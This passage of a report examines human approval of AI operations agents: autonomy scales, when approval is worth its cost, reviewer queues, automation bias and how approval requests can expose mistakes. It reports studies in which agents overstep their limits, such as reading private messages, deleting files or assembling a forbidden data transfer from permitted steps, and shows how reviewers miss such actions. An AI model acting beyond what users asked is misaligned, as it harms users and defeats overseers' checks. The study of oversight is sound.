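A team also has to decide what each approval covers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for one decision on a batch of related actions or on a whole plan. A plan to drain a site, restart a program and return the traffic would need one approval instead of three. But if the restart fails, the agent may try a step that nobody has approved. Plan approval should cover only the listed steps, and the agent should ask again before departing from them.

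*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a useful order for these decisions. Software first blocks actions that a rule forbids, then allows those that a rule classes as low-risk, and sends only the rest to a person. This limits the number of requests, because people who receive too many start approving them by reflex.

### Autonomy levels

Companies often summarise these arrangements as an autonomy level. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five for Google:

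- **L0:** people investigate alerts, approve a response and carry it out.
- **L1:** software investigates and suggests what is wrong, but a person still approves and executes any action.
- **L2:** software can also execute the action, once a person has approved the plan.
- **L3:** software approves and executes limited actions in well-defined situations. People often receive a notice, and they handle anything new.
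- **L4:** software plans a series of actions, observes their effects, tries another approach if necessary and manages the incident until the service is stable.

The whitepaper's table labels the third function "Mitigate", while the text calls it "Approval". The table's label can confuse readers because it makes L2 seem to have a person mitigating the incident while software carries out the mitigation. The text's label makes it clear that the person approves the mitigation and the software carries it out.

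Google uses L2 as a temporary stage while engineers build trust in an agent, and as a fallback. If an agent requests an L3 action when production looks abnormal, the control software lowers the request to L2 and refers it to an SRE.

Malik's scale also has five levels, but its lowest and highest levels are different. At level 0 (Advisory), the agent suggests and a person executes. At level 1 (Supervised), the agent executes after approval. At level 2 (Monitored), it acts alone and a person reviews the action later. At level 3 (Autonomous), it handles approved categories of incident without human involvement. At level 4 (Self-improving), it can also revise its own operating procedures.

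Both scales follow the pattern of an earlier one in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of underwater vehicles that people operated from the surface with varying help from a computer. The earlier scale has ten levels, from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing it all and deciding whether to tell anyone. The table shows roughly how the three scales correspond.

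| Division of work | Google | Malik | Sheridan and Verplank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides and acts unaided | L0 | – | 1 |
| Software suggests, a person decides and acts | L1 | 0 | 2–4 |
| Software acts if a person approves | L2 | 1 | 5 |
| Software acts unless a person vetoes in time | – | – | 6 |
| Software acts, then a person learns of it | L3 | 2 | 7 |
| Software acts without necessarily telling anyone | L3 | 3 | 8–10 |
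| Software manages a whole incident, changing its plan as needed | L4 | – | – |
| Software revises its own procedures | – | 4 | – |

A supplier's claim to offer "level 4" therefore means little until the buyer knows which scale the supplier is using. An agent that adapts its plan during an incident poses different risks from one that rewrites the procedures it will follow next month. Neither modern scale has a separate level for the veto period, although Sheridan and Verplank's did.

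In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated at one stage and barely automated at another. Google's first four functions closely match these stages, but in its levels, software takes them over in a fixed order. No level covers an engineer who drains a site by hand after software has checked that the other sites have room. Having software approve an action that a person then carries out can be a sensible way to prevent human mistakes.

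A more basic objection is that a single scale makes automation and human control look like opposites. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) proposes measuring them separately, so a system can score high on both. An autoscaler with limits set by engineers and a switch that stops it immediately is highly automated and still under close control. A script that an engineer must start by hand but can't stop is less automated and harder to control. Shneiderman also quotes Sheridan's later remark that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

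Scales like these may also fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, a concern that the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning share with their colleague Kaber. A level is a fair description of who has permission to act, but it isn't evidence that the person at L2 will notice a bad plan.

Assigning a level to a single action under stated conditions is more useful to a supervisor than assigning one to a whole agent, because "an L3 agent" doesn't specify which actions the level covers or when it applies. Engineers can test a rule such as "L3 for draining one site when the rest would stay below 80% of capacity, otherwise L2".

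### When approval is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows which actions justify a wait. Let *p* be the chance that an action causes harm, *c* the chance that a reviewer catches a harmful one, and *L* the loss if it goes ahead. Without approval, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With approval, it falls to *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*, but the company also pays for the delay, *D*, and the reviewer's time, *R*. Approval is therefore worthwhile if

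*p* × *c* × *L* > *D* + *R*

In the three invented cases below, the chance of harm is 1% and the reviewer catches 60% of harmful actions.

| Action | Loss if harmful | Expected gain from approval | Cost of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting one task | $500 | $3 | $10 for five minutes of an engineer's time |
| Deleting a database | $5 million | $30,000 | $200 for a careful review, with no urgency |
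| Draining a site during an outage | $400,000 | $2,400 | $10,000 for five minutes' delay |

The restart should go ahead without approval. The deletion should wait, but approval alone isn't enough, because a reviewer who misses 40% of harmful deletions still leaves an expected loss of $20,000. Disconnecting the database and keeping it for 30 days before erasing it would reduce the loss more than review would. If a mistake then causes only a $20,000 interruption, approval reduces the expected loss by only $120, which is less than the review costs.

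Letting the drain run unchecked carries an expected loss of $4,000. But the outage costs $2,000 a minute while the drain waits, so a person's approval saves money only if it takes less than 72 seconds. Software can calculate in seconds whether the remaining sites have enough capacity. Even the full simulation that Cai and colleagues ran took only 8.2 seconds on average, a delay that would cost about $270 here. If it caught 60% of harmful drains, it would still save more than $2,100 on average after that cost.

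The check also shows when it is worth waiting for a person's approval. Suppose it finds that a drain would overload the remaining sites, and suppose such drains cause harm 30% of the time. Approval would then gain an average of $72,000, while the delay would cost $10,000. Drains that pass the check can therefore run automatically, and the few that fail can go to an engineer.

The calculation omits, among other things, the good actions that reviewers reject. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an earlier analysis in NASA's archive, compares the expected value of a person and an automatic system using the rates of false alarms and misses for both. If an engineer wrongly refuses 5% of safe drains, and each refusal prolongs the outage by ten minutes, approval costs about $990 more on average.

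The calculation also treats each action separately, although one unreviewed error can lead to another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the harm per action grow as the share of unreviewed actions rises. Partial review can then be the cheapest policy, whereas with constant harm it is cheapest to review either all or none of a uniform set of actions. In one example, the harm from an action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. The model is conceptual and its numbers are illustrative, but it gives a reason to review some actions that wouldn't justify the effort on their own.

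### When nobody knows the probabilities

The 1% and 60% in these examples are invented, and a real team's estimates may be little better. A team can test a decision by working out how far *p* would have to move to change it. For the database, approval is worthwhile unless fewer than about one deletion in 15,000 is harmful. Few teams could claim to be that reliable, so most can require approval without a good estimate of *p*. For the restart, the decision changes at 3.3%, and a team running a busy service will soon have seen enough restarts to tell whether *p* is above or below that.

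For the drain, the decision changes at a harm rate of about 4.2%, and there is much less evidence. After 20 drains without harm, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above 4.2%, a team would need 71 harmless drains in a row, all during outages, because drains on quiet nights provide little evidence about dangerous conditions.

The catch rate is also uncertain. Teams can measure it by planting errors, but Ghanem points out that a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view no longer judges independently. Ghanem measures this problem by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own errors by the miss rate on errors from elsewhere. If a reviewer misses 40% of planted errors and the ratio is 2, the reviewer misses 80% of the agent's own errors, and the gain from having a person approve a drain falls from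 $2,400 to $800. For the database deletion, the gain is $10,000, which still justifies approval.

An average can also hide a loss that the company couldn't survive. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) adds a second test. An agent may proceed only if the expected loss is acceptable and the chance of a loss above a set size is below a limit. Suppose an action has a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying $20 million of data. Requiring approval saves $1,200 on average, so under the simple calculation it isn't worth a delay that costs $1,500. A company that allows at most a one-in-100,000 chance of losing more than $1 million would still require approval.

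That limit still depends on estimating a very small probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a cruder rule, in which the agent asks a person when its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a budget. The first condition depends on how well the agent estimates its own success, but the other two don't need a probability. A team can list permanent deletion as irreversible before it has any record of how often the agent gets deletions wrong.

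## How many approvals a team can handle

Actions that need approval wait in a queue, and the length of the wait depends on how often requests arrive, how long each review takes and how many people are reviewing. Telephone engineers worked out the mathematics early in the twentieth century, and call centres still use it to plan their staffing. It also gives a useful first estimate of how long software's actions will wait for an engineer's approval.

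### Review as a queue

The calculation needs four quantities:

- λ, the arrival rate, is the average number of requests per hour.
- μ, the review rate, is the number of reviews one person can complete in an hour. At six minutes a review, it is 10.
- *c* is the number of reviewers.
- ρ, the utilisation, is λ ÷ (*c* × μ), the share of the reviewers' time that reviews take up.

Two reviewers at six minutes a review can clear 20 requests an hour. If only 10 arrive, utilisation is 50%, but some requests still have to wait because they don't arrive evenly. When three come in within a minute, one of them waits even if both reviewers were idle beforehand. The average time before a review starts is

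mean wait = *P* ÷ (*c*μ − λ)

where *P* is the chance that a new request finds every reviewer busy. The Erlang C formula, named after the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang, gives *P*. With *a* = λ ÷ μ,

*P* = *B* ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*c*−1)/(*c*−1)! + *B*), where *B* = *a*^*c* ÷ (*c*! × (1 − ρ))

At 10 requests an hour, *a* is 1 and *B* is 1 ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 1, so *P* is 1 ÷ (1 + 1 + 1), or one third. The mean wait is one third of a request divided by 10 requests an hour, or 2 minutes. With two reviewers, the formula reduces to review time × ρ² ÷ (1 − ρ²).

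| Requests an hour | Utilisation | Mean wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 14 | 70% | 6 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 11 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 26 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 56 minutes |
| 40 | 200% | Grows without limit |

Going from 10 requests an hour to 18 raises the workload by 80% and the wait nearly thirteenfold. Reviewers can't use an idle ten minutes to handle requests that haven't arrived yet, and a busy team has little spare time to catch up later. At 40 requests an hour, the backlog grows by 20 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 160 requests are waiting, and both reviewers would need another full shift to clear them even if no more arrived.

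The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, that reviewers take them in order, and that review times vary in a particular way, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Real reviews can vary more. Suppose nine requests in ten are restarts that take two minutes to review, and the tenth is a database change that takes 42. The average is still six minutes, but a standard correction for the extra variation raises the mean wait at 10 requests an hour from 2 minutes to about 5. Most of the requests waiting behind a database change are restarts, so a separate queue for short reviews helps.

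### Bursts and interruptions

Requests to approve production changes often aren't independent, because a single fault can prompt many agents to act. Suppose an eight-hour shift brings 16 requests at scattered times and 30 more at once when a site fails. Reviews take up only 29% of the two reviewers' shift, but the 30 simultaneous requests wait 42 minutes on average, and the last two wait 84. If ordinary traffic were 10 requests an hour, it would use half of the team's capacity, and the team would need about three hours to clear the burst.

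The real wait may be longer, because the people who approve requests are often also handling the incident. If one of the two reviewers is leading the response, capacity falls to 10 requests an hour just as demand peaks. Google requires agents to get approval when production looks abnormal, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that SREs can also withdraw agents' permission to act alone across the whole fleet during a severe outage. Both precautions are sensible, but they could create many requests while reviewers are busy with the incident.

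The robotaxi company Waymo received a burst of confirmation requests from its cars on December 20, 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the spike in requests created a backlog. The delayed answers sometimes added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves, then announced a software update that gives them more context about regional power cuts.

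Waymo probably has enough remote assistants for an ordinary day. Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They can manage an occasional request from each car as long as the requests come at different times. A supervisor of operations agents should therefore look for shared conditions, such as a failed monitoring system, that would make every agent send a request at once.

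Average workloads can be particularly misleading when estimating how many approvals a team can handle. *Reverse to Advance*, a 2026 paper on training robots, uses tests of a single robot to estimate that ten robots sharing an operator would take up 8.5% to 30.8% of the operator's time, depending on the task. But the paper notes that these averages set no upper bound on how many alerts arrive together or how long a robot waits.

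The utilisation figure leaves out the time lost to interruptions. At 10 requests an hour, each of the two reviewers handles five, which takes half the hour. If getting back into other work takes five minutes after each review, that uses another 25 minutes and leaves only five. A team that looks half idle would then have almost no time to write software, although Google reserves half of an SRE's time for development.

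Switching also slows reviews, because a reviewer has to work out what is happening before judging the request. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, call this cognitive reorientation. They couldn't measure it separately in their experiments, because cursor movements showed when an operator had selected a drone but not when the operator had understood its situation. Even a short delay matters on a busy team. If reorientation adds two minutes to a six-minute review, two reviewers can clear 15 requests an hour instead of 20. At 14 requests an hour, the mean wait rises from 6 minutes to 54.

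### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study robots ask how many machines one person can run at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the fan-out. Applied to agents, it is

agents per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to understand the robot's situation and give it new instructions. If an operations agent can work for 50 minutes before it needs a decision, and each decision takes five minutes, the fan-out, or number of agents one person can supervise, is 50 ÷ 5 + 1 = 11. The person spends five minutes on each agent in turn and returns to the first after 55 minutes, just as it needs another decision.

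The formula describes a perfect rotation in which the person is always busy. Real agents need help at irregular intervals, so several will sometimes need it at once. If both times vary at random around the same averages, a queueing model for a fixed group of machines gives an average wait of 11 minutes, with about two of the eleven agents waiting at any moment. With eight agents, the average wait falls to between five and six minutes, and the person is busy two-thirds of the time.

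That is close to a practical limit. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. They also proposed adding wait time to the formula:

vehicles per person = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait time) + 1

Wait time includes the time a vehicle spends in the queue and the time the operator takes to notice that it needs help. If these total five minutes in the example above, the fan-out drops from 11 to 6.

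In an experiment to measure the waits, 12 people each supervised four simulated military aircraft in two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Including wait times lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the software gave. Most of the waiting happened because the operator had not noticed a problem. These delays averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds when an aircraft waited while the operator dealt with another one.

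The 36% reduction came from the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. A veto period therefore shortens the queue but doesn't ensure that anyone is paying attention. The worst result came from a version that predicted busy periods and suggested how to avoid them. Operators became absorbed in improving the schedule and overlooked aircraft that needed attention. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, a dashboard that recommends many small improvements could distract an engineer in the same way.

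In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), twelve people directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots that collected objects from a maze, and lost any robot still inside after eight minutes. The number of objects collected rose with the number of robots up to six, then levelled off. But people lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four, so the best overall results came with four to six. The more robots they had, the less often they attended to the one that most needed help.

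The experiment also showed a weakness in the fan-out formula. People with two robots kept adjusting routes that were already adequate, while people with eight left the robots alone until they reached their goals. Measured neglect time and predicted fan-out therefore both grew with the number of robots. None of the four prediction methods that Crandall and Cummings tested was consistently accurate. The version with wait times was fairly consistent, but it predicted too few robots. Neglect time measured while each engineer supervises two agents isn't a reliable basis for deciding whether an engineer can supervise ten.

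Limits varied in other experiments. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood studied people directing simulated robots in a search task. The benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator commanded between eight and twelve. Cummings and Mitchell surveyed simulations and found limits from one to twelve aircraft. These numbers depend heavily on the task, and none comes from cloud operations, where an engineer may need much longer to understand a request.

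Fan-out is still useful for a first estimate. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, used it to choose fleet sizes. It weighted each kind of interaction by how often it occurs, and a team can do the same for quick restarts and slow database reviews. The team should then test the estimate under realistic conditions, including an incident in which several agents need help at the same time.

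### How fast the work is growing

Papapanagiotou and colleagues plan for four- to tenfold growth in code, which is a target and a projection, not a measurement. If approval requests also quadrupled, a team that comfortably handles 10 an hour would face 40, and its backlog would never stop growing.

Some measured evidence comes from code review, where engineers approve changes before a deployer releases them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 196,212 pull requests and include logs of when each developer used AI tools.

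He and colleagues estimated the effect of AI by comparing each developer's monthly output before and after adoption, then subtracting the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and rose further as they used it more. Their main estimate is a 46% gain at the level of use in April 2026. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled over the period, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, but that increase also includes the effects of company-wide changes.

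Review didn't keep pace. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times from early 2025, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests for each reviewer. The company absorbed much of the difference by reviewing less:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
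| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests was growing. If the earlier shares held in early 2025, the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32% ÷ 11%). The number that got a written comment rose by about two-thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. He and colleagues found that the median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout, while the median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. Thoughtful review seems to have increased only because more people were reviewing.

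An overloaded approval queue is likely to behave this way in practice. The simple model predicts an endless backlog, but people can shorten their reviews or let some requests through without one. A stable wait is therefore weak evidence that a team has enough reviewers. The company did see some delay, with pull requests labelled as AI-written taking about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

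The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but many defects never lead to a reversal, and the study didn't measure production incidents. Developers chose when to adopt AI, so the estimates of its effect are weaker than those from a randomised trial. The review figures are weaker still because they describe one company over time, with no other company for comparison. The company studied set no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new code repositories, so He and colleagues treat their productivity results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

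When developers write more code, changes to production don't necessarily increase as much. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Automatic completion raised commits by 40%, adding interactive coding agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Software releases increased much less. In four app marketplaces, the study found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

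They attribute the difference to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means neither can easily replace the other. In the standard economic model, with equal weight on both, quadrupling AI effort while human effort stays the same would raise output by only 25%, and even unlimited AI effort couldn't raise it by more than 26%. A team that forecasts its approval load should therefore count releases and agents' actions rather than lines of code or commits.

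Neither study counted approvals of production actions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say how many requests Google's SREs receive or how long they take to answer. Seven autonomous-vehicle companies answered questions from US Senator Ed Markey, but none disclosed how often remote assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo's ratio of one assistant for every 43 cars therefore doesn't show how busy the assistants are.

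A team can collect these figures by logging when each request arrives, when someone opens it and when they decide. It should report the busiest hour and the longest waits as well as the averages. It should also track how often reviewers approve without opening the evidence, because a falling review time may mean they have stopped reading it.

### Ways to shorten the queue

The table starts with two reviewers who receive 18 requests an hour and spend six minutes on each. The last column shows the average wait when 30 requests arrive at once to an empty queue.

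| Change | Mean wait at 18 an hour | Mean wait in a burst of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| A third fewer requests | 3.4 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Four-minute reviews | 2.3 minutes | 28 minutes |
| A third reviewer | 1.8 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Batches of three related requests, at nine minutes a batch | About 5 minutes, including the time to fill a batch | 18 minutes |
| A policy that covers half of the requests | 1.5 minutes | 20 minutes |

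Any of these changes would cut the ordinary wait to a few minutes, because each lowers utilisation to 60% or less. Because the burst would still cause harmful delays, the team should also rank requests by urgency so that an action that would end an outage doesn't wait behind routine restarts.

Reducing the number of requests is usually the best place to start, since human approval adds little to some of them. Waymo attempted this with a software update, because a car with information about a regional power cut may have less need to send a request about each dark traffic signal. The danger is that a team will remove requests because they are numerous rather than because they are safe to remove.

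Batching suits requests with a common cause. A reviewer given twenty proposals to restart copies of the same failing program needs to diagnose the problem only once and can then check each proposal quickly. Batching also reduces interruptions. A reviewer who handles routine requests once an hour loses five minutes to switching instead of 25, but requests wait about 30 minutes on average. That delay is acceptable for removing unused machines but not for a drain during an outage. Reviewers also need to be able to reject single items in a batch, or they could approve one bad action along with nineteen good ones.

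Faster reviews are an improvement only if the reviewer still examines the action. A request that includes the action's expected effect, the evidence and the command to reverse the action saves the reviewer from searching for them. Reviews can also become faster without anyone deciding they should, as the approvals without comment at He and colleagues' company show.

More reviewers help most when they share one queue. Two teams with one reviewer each, both receiving nine requests an hour, have a mean wait of 54 minutes. If the two reviewers share the 18 requests, the mean wait is 26 minutes. The advantage disappears if each reviewer has to learn the other team's service during the review. Staffing also becomes expensive as volume grows. At 40 requests an hour, five reviewers would reduce the mean wait to about three minutes but would be busy 80% of the time. Keeping that figure below 70% takes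 six reviewers. Having six on duty around the clock requires 1,008 hours a week, or about 25 full-time engineers, and twice as many if none of them spends more than half their time on review.

When engineers approve policies instead of single actions, their work need not grow with every action. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want engineers to review designs, intentions and policies, and to agree on a detailed specification with an AI before it writes the code. In operations, a person might approve a rule that lets agents restart up to two copies of a program at a time while the others are healthy. If the rule takes three hours to write and review, and approving each restart would have taken six minutes, the rule saves time after the first 30 restarts. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* explains that robot operators gain in the same way when one command directs a whole group.

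A mistake in a policy affects every action the policy allows, so reviewing one should take far more than six minutes. Policies also help least in unusual conditions. The restart rule stops applying when the other copies are unhealthy, so every restart again needs a person's approval. In a burst where no request met its policy's conditions, the average wait would rise from 20 minutes back to 42. A team that relies on policies should plan its staffing for incidents in which they don't apply, or decide in advance which actions agents must leave undone until someone is free.

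## Whether approvals catch mistakes

Having enough reviewers to answer every request doesn't ensure that anyone checks the actions. A reviewer can approve an action with one click, and the log looks the same whether or not they first checked it against evidence that could show it to be wrong. For a request to drain a site, that evidence would include how much room the other sites have for its traffic.

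### Why reviewers miss faults

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for relevant information oneself. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on it and distinguishes errors of omission from errors of commission. An engineer makes an omission error by failing to notice that a site is full because the agent didn't mention it, and a commission error by approving the agent's proposal to drain the wrong site.

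Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in a 1999 experiment with students doing simulated flight tasks. Some students had only instruments, which were always correct. Others also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time.

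Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions didn't prevent it. A second approver who reads the same proposal may therefore make the same mistake, and a reminder to be careful probably won't help. They also found that people monitor automation less well when they have other tasks to do at the same time, as on-call engineers normally do.

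Reviewers also detect less the longer they watch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which asks users for permission before it runs commands. In the test, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Once in each session, the permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

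Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, and the testers had no code of their own at risk. The post also doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt came at a random time, so testers who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. But even twice the measured catch rate would be far below the 60% assumed in the earlier cost examples. At 13.6%, the expected gain from having a person approve a drain falls from $2,400 to about $540.

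The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. People who almost never find anything tend to stop looking sooner. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

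Reviewers may therefore get worse at catching mistakes as an agent gets better. Suppose an agent improves from 100 harmful proposals in every 1,000 to 10. At the miss rates from the luggage experiment, reviewers would let through 3 harmful proposals instead of 16. Users would still be much safer, but the harm would fall about fivefold rather than tenfold.

None of these experiments involved SREs approving production changes. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in network and cloud operations, calls such findings "transferred" evidence and separates them from tests of operations agents. SREs know their systems better than a student knows a flight simulator and have more to lose, but they also review changes while tired or busy with an incident. The experiments are therefore a more reliable guide to the direction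 of the effects than to their size.

### What an approval rate shows

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. The posts don't say whether both figures count prompts in the same way, so the rise isn't good evidence that users became less careful. When the agent presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time. This suggests they read plans more closely, though they may also reject a harmless plan because they want something different.

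Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. According to Blockchain News, another Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run without any approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes this as a change from approving each step to stepping in when something looks unusual. Stepping in works for a coding task that lasts an hour, but a drain can take effect before anyone notices it.

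The reasons for the change are uncertain. *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study reposted by The Greek Courier, suggests that users' trust grows steadily. It also notes that Claude Code asks about every action by default, so some users may just be changing a setting they never wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, also points to habit, fatigue and the need to keep moving. Some interviewees had stopped reviewing because there was too much information and too little time.

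The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reads the 93% figure as an admission that human review isn't working. That may be true, but an approval rate can't show it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are harmful:

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Harmful actions stopped | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 99% | 10 | 0 |
| Catches half of the harmful actions and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones | 97.5% | 5 | About 20 |
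| Rejects 25 proposals at random | 97.5% | 0.25 on average | About 25 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 |

A reviewer who catches half of the harmful actions has the same approval rate as one who picks at random, and a perfect reviewer has a higher rate than both. A high rate doesn't show that the agent is good either, because a reviewer who approves everything has a 100% rate with any agent.

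The reviewer who catches half lets five harmful actions through and is wrong in four out of five rejections. Leaving aside the time it takes, this review is worthwhile if a harmful action does more than four times as much damage as blocking a good one. Deleting a database easily meets that condition, but a drain during an outage may not.

A reviewer can always catch more by rejecting more. Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, separates this kind of suspicion from the ability to tell good proposals from bad ones. It measures that ability as

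*d′* = *z*(share of harmful proposals rejected) − *z*(share of good proposals rejected)

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. For the reviewer who catches half, *d′* is 0 − (−2.05) = 2.05. To catch 80% with the same ability, this reviewer would have to reject about 11% of the good proposals, or 110 instead of 20. To catch more without blocking so much useful work, the reviewer needs better evidence or more time.

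Reviewers' sense of control is also a poor guide to whether approvals catch mistakes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action and allowed 40% of the unrequested ones.

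In a second group, a language model handled eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the participant. Seven of those ten were unrequested, and participants approved 46% of these, so removing routine requests didn't make people stricter. In a third group, participants first wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about under their rules. All three groups reported a strong sense of control.

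The comparison with the third group is less certain, because people saw only the requests that their own rules produced, and Yan recruited some of them later, without random assignment. Still, the result is a warning for teams that write policies to shorten their approval queues. A rule that requires approval postpones the decision, and people may be more willing to approve an action because they remember writing a rule about it.

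### A request that a reviewer can check

Sometimes the reviewer is not asked, or cannot tell from the prompt what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

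An action can also be harmful because of what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks fine on its own. In production, an agent might lower one site's minimum number of copies at noon and ask to drain another site at six. A reviewer who sees only the drain request won't know that the first site has lost its spare capacity.

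They tested four versions of an approval request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless proposals.

| What the request showed | Harmful proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The description and the exact details of the command | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
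| The exact details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Volunteers with more information also rejected more harmless proposals, so part of the improvement could come from greater suspicion. If volunteers with the fullest version had been more suspicious than those with the short description but no better at judging, they would have caught about 57% of the harmful proposals, according to a rough estimate from the signal detection formula. They caught 76%, so the information did help them judge.

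Most of the gain came from adding facts. The benefit of organising the same facts around their combined effect is uncertain, because the estimated reduction of 7.9 percentage points has an interval that includes zero. The organised version didn't help with violations that depended on several earlier steps, as volunteers approved 7 of 30 with either version.

Half of the proposals in this experiment were harmful, a far larger share than in production. If only 10 in 1,000 were harmful and the rates stayed the same, reviewers with the fullest version would stop seven or eight of them and block about 140 good actions. The rates would probably fall, because people tend to reject less when they rarely see a harmful proposal. This may partly explain why Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command while busy with other work, caught so many fewer than these volunteers, who were only reviewing.

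For an operations agent, a request to drain one of five sites might contain the following:

| Part of the request | Example | Mistake it can expose |
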